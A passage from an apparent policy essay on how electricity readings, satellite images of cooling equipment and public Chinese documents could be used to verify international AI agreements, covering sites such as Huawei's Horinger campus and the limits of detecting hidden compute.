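Chen and colleagues note that estimates of the carbon emissions from a single training job can differ by 30% to 45% between cloud platforms. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, say that a site's energy use can give a reasonable approximation of its FLOP, but warn that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. The chip count gives a firmer limit on this site's FLOP. Even at full rated speed, 10,000 H100s can do only about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days, so the site would need almost four months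 to complete a 10^26 run by itself, or about eleven months at a realistic speed.

**Readings every 15 minutes** would also show how the site's power use varies over the month. If it stays close to 12 MW on weekdays, weekends and holidays, the site probably isn't serving the public directly, unless demand is so high that its chips are always busy. The official could date the start and end of a long job and estimate how much of the site it used.

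Interruptions to training would provide another clue. Meta recorded 466 during 54 days of training Llama 3, more than eight a day. If the 12 MW site fell to 5 MW for five minutes while a job restarted, the 15-minute reading would average about 9.7 MW, a drop that should be obvious. Shorter pauses would be hard to separate from ordinary variation. Independent inference servers would rarely all stop at once, so repeated drops across the whole site point to one large job, though it could be a scientific simulation rather than AI training. Batch inference, smoothed training or a hidden cryptocurrency mine could all produce a steady load without such drops.

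Authorities can use 15-minute electricity readings to choose which sites to inspect, but the readings are too weak to prove that a company trained a model. If officials cut off a customer's power because its load was flat, they would sometimes be punishing a company for using its chips efficiently.

An official with per-second power readings from each rack could check whether the racks' power draw rises and falls together. If 300 racks follow the same pattern for two months and the rest of the site doesn't, those racks are very probably working on one job. Multiplying the number of chips in them by the hours they ran gives a far better estimate of the job's size than the site meter can. This works even when the site has several tenants, as long as any smoothing of the power draw happens outside the racks. It wouldn't reliably distinguish a new model's main training from further training of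 an old one.

None of the systems described above is known to give the state these traces routinely. Inspectors check raw meter data, but only for the equipment as a whole. An authority that could demand rack readings could also demand the cluster's job records, which would contain much more information. The rack readings would then be most useful for checking that the records were complete.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how states could use sensors such as power meters in the chip-hour accounting mentioned earlier. Inspectors would first confirm that the declared jobs are genuine, for example by re-running parts of them on computers that both sides trust. They would then compare the computing those jobs needed with the total estimated from the sensor readings.

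At the 12 MW site, the meter reading implies 7.2 million chip-hours in the month. If the job records added up to only 4.4 million, the missing 2.8 million would be about what DeepSeek reported for training V3. A 15% error in the power used per chip would account for about 1.1 million of the missing chip-hours, and the rest would still need an explanation. A missing job of half a million chip-hours would be too small to distinguish from that error.

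Baker and colleagues list several problems to solve before states could rely on this, including how to predict the power a given job should use on a given cluster and how to detect jobs designed to pass the re-run. Chinese regulators would have an easier task with a domestic company, because they could compare the records with the grid company's meter readings, interview the engineers and return to the site the next day.

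## What could foreign governments and outside researchers see?

Foreign governments and researchers can read what Chinese government offices and companies publish about a data center. They can buy satellite images of it and estimate its power from its cooling equipment, but they can't read China's electricity meters. Governments also have intelligence agencies, whose abilities are mostly secret.

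### What Chinese documents reveal

Outsiders can usually trace a new data center in China through investment approvals, tenders for buildings and servers, and sometimes company filings. Together these records can show the owner, the location, the number of racks, the planned energy use and occasionally the type of chip. Projects that involve state secrets skip energy review and are unlikely to leave many of these records.

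In July 2025, Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* described plans, found in such documents, to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centers in western China. Selling those chips to China required an American license, and the US government hadn't granted any. Tom's Hardware's summary of the investigation, *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, counts 39 projects, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai. About 70% of the capacity, or some 80,500 H100 and H200 chips, was meant for one state-owned site in Yiwu County, Xinjiang.

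At 1.56 kW per chip, including cooling, the Yiwu chips would draw about 126 MW and use 1,100 GWh a year, or 135,000 tonnes of coal equivalent. Anyone who found the site's review opinion could compare that annual energy use with the approved level. A much lower approved level would suggest that the owner didn't expect to run that many chips.

Documents can also reveal sites that are too small to recognize from space. The company Nyocor planned about 5,000 H100s, which would draw roughly 8 MW. A news article carried by LexisNexis describes a tender in which a firm owned by a county government in Jiangsu sought 384 H200 chips. Those would draw about 0.6 MW, which is below the threshold for energy review in Inner Mongolia.

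But a plan to install chips doesn't prove that anyone has them, and the documents didn't explain how the companies would get them. Bloomberg found no evidence that China had 115,000 of the chips or could gather that many, or that the smaller numbers already in the country had gone to large central sites. Two senior Biden administration officials estimated that China had closer to 25,000. People familiar with American investigations into chip smuggling told Bloomberg that they hadn't known about the building work in Xinjiang, even though public documents described it. The journalists also asked eight operators in Yiwu for interviews, but none took place.

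Figures in official statements can be ambiguous too. Tom's Hardware reports that Xinjiang had already built a data center with 24,000 PFLOPS of computing, which it equates to about 12,000 H100s. That conversion is correct for 8-bit arithmetic, but if the officials were counting in 16-bit arithmetic, as China's national totals do, the figure equals about 24,000 H100s.

Some project documents are still public. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a local government in Inner Mongolia announced in September 2026 that one building on a Huawei campus had completed its acceptance filing, a formal step before it can open. Shanghai's inspection list of August 2026 names 94 computing facilities but doesn't include electricity figures. It's harder to know whether companies still name banned chips in their tenders, because Bloomberg's article gave them a good reason to stop.

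### Estimating power from satellite images

Nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually sits outside the building or on its roof. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how Epoch, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, uses this equipment to estimate a site's power.

Epoch's researchers learn of a site from news, company announcements or earlier images. They then look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation, a combination that distinguishes an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. In China a plain rectangular building often covers the substation, but the cables coming out of it are still visible. The researchers next count the cooling units and measure features such as the number and diameter of their fans. A statistical model, which they built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling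 products, converts those measurements into cooling capacity. The power follows from a short formula:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Multiplying the IT power by the power usage effectiveness (PUE) at peak load gives the whole facility's power. Epoch saw seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans, at a Google building in Nebraska and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling capacity, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

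Most estimates are rougher than that. Epoch's analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so an estimate of 100 MW would normally mean between 71 and 140 MW. The product specifications allow errors of up to a factor of two. Epoch's model produced estimates between 77% and 118% of the other figures available, but Epoch had adjusted the model using those same comparisons, so they are a weak test. Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause a much larger error, as when Epoch calculated an unrealistic 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

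The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyze the images. The research firm SemiAnalysis also uses satellite imagery in its own model, which it sells privately. A government that wanted to accuse another of breaking an agreement would therefore need its own analysts, or at least an estimate that others could repeat.

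### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Epoch's most detailed study of a Chinese site covers Huawei's campus at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined high-resolution images of the campus's three zones. The buildings in all three look nearly the same, but those in the northern zone have far fewer cooling towers, so the researchers excluded them as unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. They estimated that the four remaining buildings could support 286 MW of IT load.

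Three of the four sites were already running. In one image, vapor appears to rise from a cooling tower. In another, colored ghost images surround the fans, which happens when something moves while a satellite records colors one at a time. Cars had also appeared outside one building.

Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch checked its 286 MW estimate against the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW). Both figures are close enough to support the estimate, but it may be a little high. At a PUE of 1.2, an IT load of 286 MW would need 343 MW from the grid, which is more than the substation figure.

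Epoch's estimate of the power in use also depends on the share of racks occupied, which satellites cannot measure. Epoch multiplies the buildings' capacity by about 76%, the reported share for the Horinger area, to get 170 MW for the three running buildings. Assuming that Huawei's chips take four months to go from sale to operation, Cottier and Bye estimate that the campus has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these have the same rated speed as an estimated 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

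At 35% of rated speed, 81,000 H100s would finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 41 days. The ends of the confidence interval give 93 days and 24 days. A foreign government could be confident that Huawei had the capacity for such a run, but the images don't show whether it has done one. Epoch's published timeline records signs of activity at the first building in June 2025 and again in March 2026. That gap of almost nine months is long enough for two 90-day runs.

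Satellites are better at giving early warning. Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building was operating by June 2025. Low-resolution images, which are free and frequent, are enough to show cleared land and new buildings. Another government would have had well over a year to ask about the site before any chips were running there.

Epoch AI doesn't give the share of China's AI computing that its database covers. Its *AI data centers* estimates that the database's 86 sites, most of them American, had 44% of the world's AI computing in September 2026. By 6 November the estimate was 45%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 78%. Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents are about 4% of the 1,882 EFLOPS of AI computing that China reported for March 2026. Cottier and Bye searched the major Chinese hubs and found two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed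 it, VNET's in Ulanqab and Huawei's in Wuhu. Most of China's AI computing therefore seems to be at smaller sites, and Epoch warns that sites under 100 MW may add up to a lot.

### How small can a facility be and still be found?

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, tracking new chips into monitored sites, and finding chips hidden from the system. They conclude that as forbidden training runs get smaller, finding hidden chips is the first task to become impossible, because smaller buildings give fewer signs and there are more ordinary buildings they could be mistaken for.

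For facilities that nobody is trying to hide, they put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 MW, which they equate with 10,000 H100-equivalents. (Nvidia's specifications imply closer to 13 MW for that many chips, before cooling.) The limit depends mainly on cooling equipment, because cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. A building for 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor area. A cooling tower on a building that small is suspicious, because only 3% of US commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have one.

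The table lists their descriptions of three sizes and the time each would need for a 10^25 FLOP training run at 35% of rated speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from above | Where else it is common | Time for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | very large buildings | 33 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 11 months |
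| 100 | 0.1 MW | a few outdoor condensers | ordinary shops and offices | 9 years |

The 10 MW limit is useful for monitoring a training threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because a site just under the limit would need eleven months to complete a run that large. It is much less useful for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which a 5 MW site would reach in a little over two months.

The evidence for the 10 MW limit comes from Joshua Clymer's 2025 classifier, a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. It found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their number rests on this single analysis. The analysis shows that detection is possible at 10 MW, but not that smaller sites are undetectable. More effort might find them, and intelligence agencies may already be able to.

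China's reliance on its own chips makes its sites somewhat easier to find, because those chips use more power for the same computing. Matching 10,000 H100s takes about 13,000 Ascend 910C chips, which draw nearly 20 MW at full load, 50% more than the H100s. This advantage for observers will shrink as Chinese chips improve and a 10 MW site can do more computing each year.

Electricity records could help identify data centers in buildings that look ordinary from above. A utility could search for loads that stay high and flat day and night, which would provide evidence independent of satellite images. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also have flat loads. A 10 MW data center stands out from most customers but not from these, and a 0.1 MW one is among a huge number of similar loads. Koopmanschap and Barten also stress that the search needs the utility's cooperation.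 A foreign government doesn't need permission to buy satellite images of Inner Mongolia, but it can't make the grid company hand over a list of its large customers.

### Sites that someone is trying to hide

These estimates all assume that the owner isn't hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can fully rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger one would be difficult to conceal.

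A cooling tower looks odd on a small building, but 43% of American commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have one. A company that put its 10,000 chips in a corner of a large factory would therefore remove the clearest sign of a data center. The chips would still give off heat, which is why Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centers, but a working factory gives off heat as well.

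A site could also generate its own power, which would leave nothing in the grid company's records. Koopmanschap and Barten call this kind of concealment relatively straightforward at any scale. Solar power would make the site larger and more visible, since 100 MW of computing running day and night would need at least 550 MW of panels, covering more than five square kilometers. But western China has many solar farms, so another one might not attract attention. Scher and Thiergart mention a more compact source, the nuclear reactors on some aircraft carriers, which produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity. For comparison, 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW.

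The number of chips produced limits how large a hidden cluster could be. According to Epoch data cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to a company. Epoch attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for worldwide. A hidden cluster could then have at most about a million chips, and it is very unlikely that all of them would be in one place. The limit is still weak, because a million chips is about nine times the number at Horinger.

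### Energy monitoring in proposals for international agreements

Wasil and colleagues propose energy monitoring as one way to verify AI agreements, using it to judge whether a facility exceeds the permitted size. They class it among national technical means, the methods a country can use to watch another without its help. Koopmanschap and Barten's point about utilities makes that classification doubtful, at least for China. A foreign government can observe the size of a site's substation and cooling without help, which shows how much power the site could use, but the grid company holds the records of actual consumption.

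Scher and Thiergart propose analyzing the power grid and off-grid generation to find large AI data centers. They cite an estimate of about 500 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, few enough to check individually. Koopmanschap and Barten use a range of 335 to 1,325 from the same source and warn that it probably leaves out many Chinese sites. A few hundred inspectors could visit even 1,325 sites in a year, but checking all the buildings that might be disguised data centers would take them much longer.

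Baker and colleagues would use power meters mainly inside data centers that a country has already declared. To find undeclared ones, they would rely on inspections, satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers and supplier records, since a data center needs many specialized components besides AI chips. They warn that some of these methods would struggle to find a site that was underwater or kept very secret. Whistleblowers and the tracing of chips from factory to owner could still work even if a country spread its AI development over fairly small clusters.

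Scher is also the lead author of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that treats electricity as one of the easier kinds of evidence to gather. It argues that even public satellite images show the transmission lines to aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which need about as much power as a large data center. It adds that large data centers on buried lines probably don't exist yet. It suggests that inspectors might have to visit every aluminum smelter to check that it hasn't been converted into a data center. China makes more aluminum than any other country, so it would receive many of these visits.

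The draft treaty would also require declarations from owners of clusters above a threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten give that threshold as 16 H100s, which draw about 25 kW with cooling. No satellite or grid operator could identify a cluster that small, so at that size the treaty would depend on chip records and on people reporting each other.

### Would a rival government believe the grid company's figures?

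According to the draft treaty, electricity data will probably be easier to share than other intelligence because it's generally less sensitive. Beijing may disagree, since detailed load data would show which substations supply its factories and military bases, and how busy the factories are.

Even if China shared the data, foreign governments would have reason to doubt it. The grid companies that control the billing meters are state-owned, so a government suspected of breaking a promise not to run large training jobs would control the companies supplying the evidence. A company could leave out a site, list it as a factory or report half its consumption. Chinese officials have already falsified electricity records to hide computing from their own government, as the court found in the case of Xiao Yi in Jiangxi, and Washington would be even less likely to notice. Comparing the shared data with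 national totals wouldn't expose a hidden 100 MW site, which would use about 0.9 TWh a year, less than 0.01% of China's electricity. Beijing would have similar doubts about figures it received through Washington, although American utilities are mostly private.

Meters that both governments install and seal would solve part of the problem. Each government could receive the readings directly, and neither could replace a meter without the other's knowledge. The meters would have to cover every power supply to the site, including private lines and on-site generators, and the governments could install them only at sites they both knew about.

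Satellite estimates could then test the reported figures. The three running buildings at Horinger have an estimated IT load of 170 MW, which at a PUE of 1.2 is 204 MW, or about 1,800 GWh over a year at full use. If the grid company reported 600 GWh, an error of 1.4 times in Epoch's estimate couldn't explain the gap. The chips might be idle, though, and checking that would require a visit. A smaller understatement would be harder to detect, because the company could leave out 20% of the site's use and stay well within the error of the satellite estimate. A fifth of the site's chips could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in about three weeks.

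Site visits are therefore hard to avoid. Inspectors could count running racks, check the meters and look for cables that bypass them. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections, in which one side asks to inspect a particular site. Agreeing to a visit would be a big step for Beijing, and Bloomberg describes the authorities in Xinjiang as particularly suspicious of foreigners. Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

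### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's statement that the dialogue would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The two are almost identical, except that Washington calls the technology "super intelligence", and their passages on the dialogue mention neither electricity nor data centers.

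They weren't on the American agenda for the next meeting either. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The meeting was due to take place in Shenzhen alongside a regional summit on 18 and 19 November. Either government could presumably use the incident channel to ask about a suspicious site, but the published wording doesn't oblige the other to answer.
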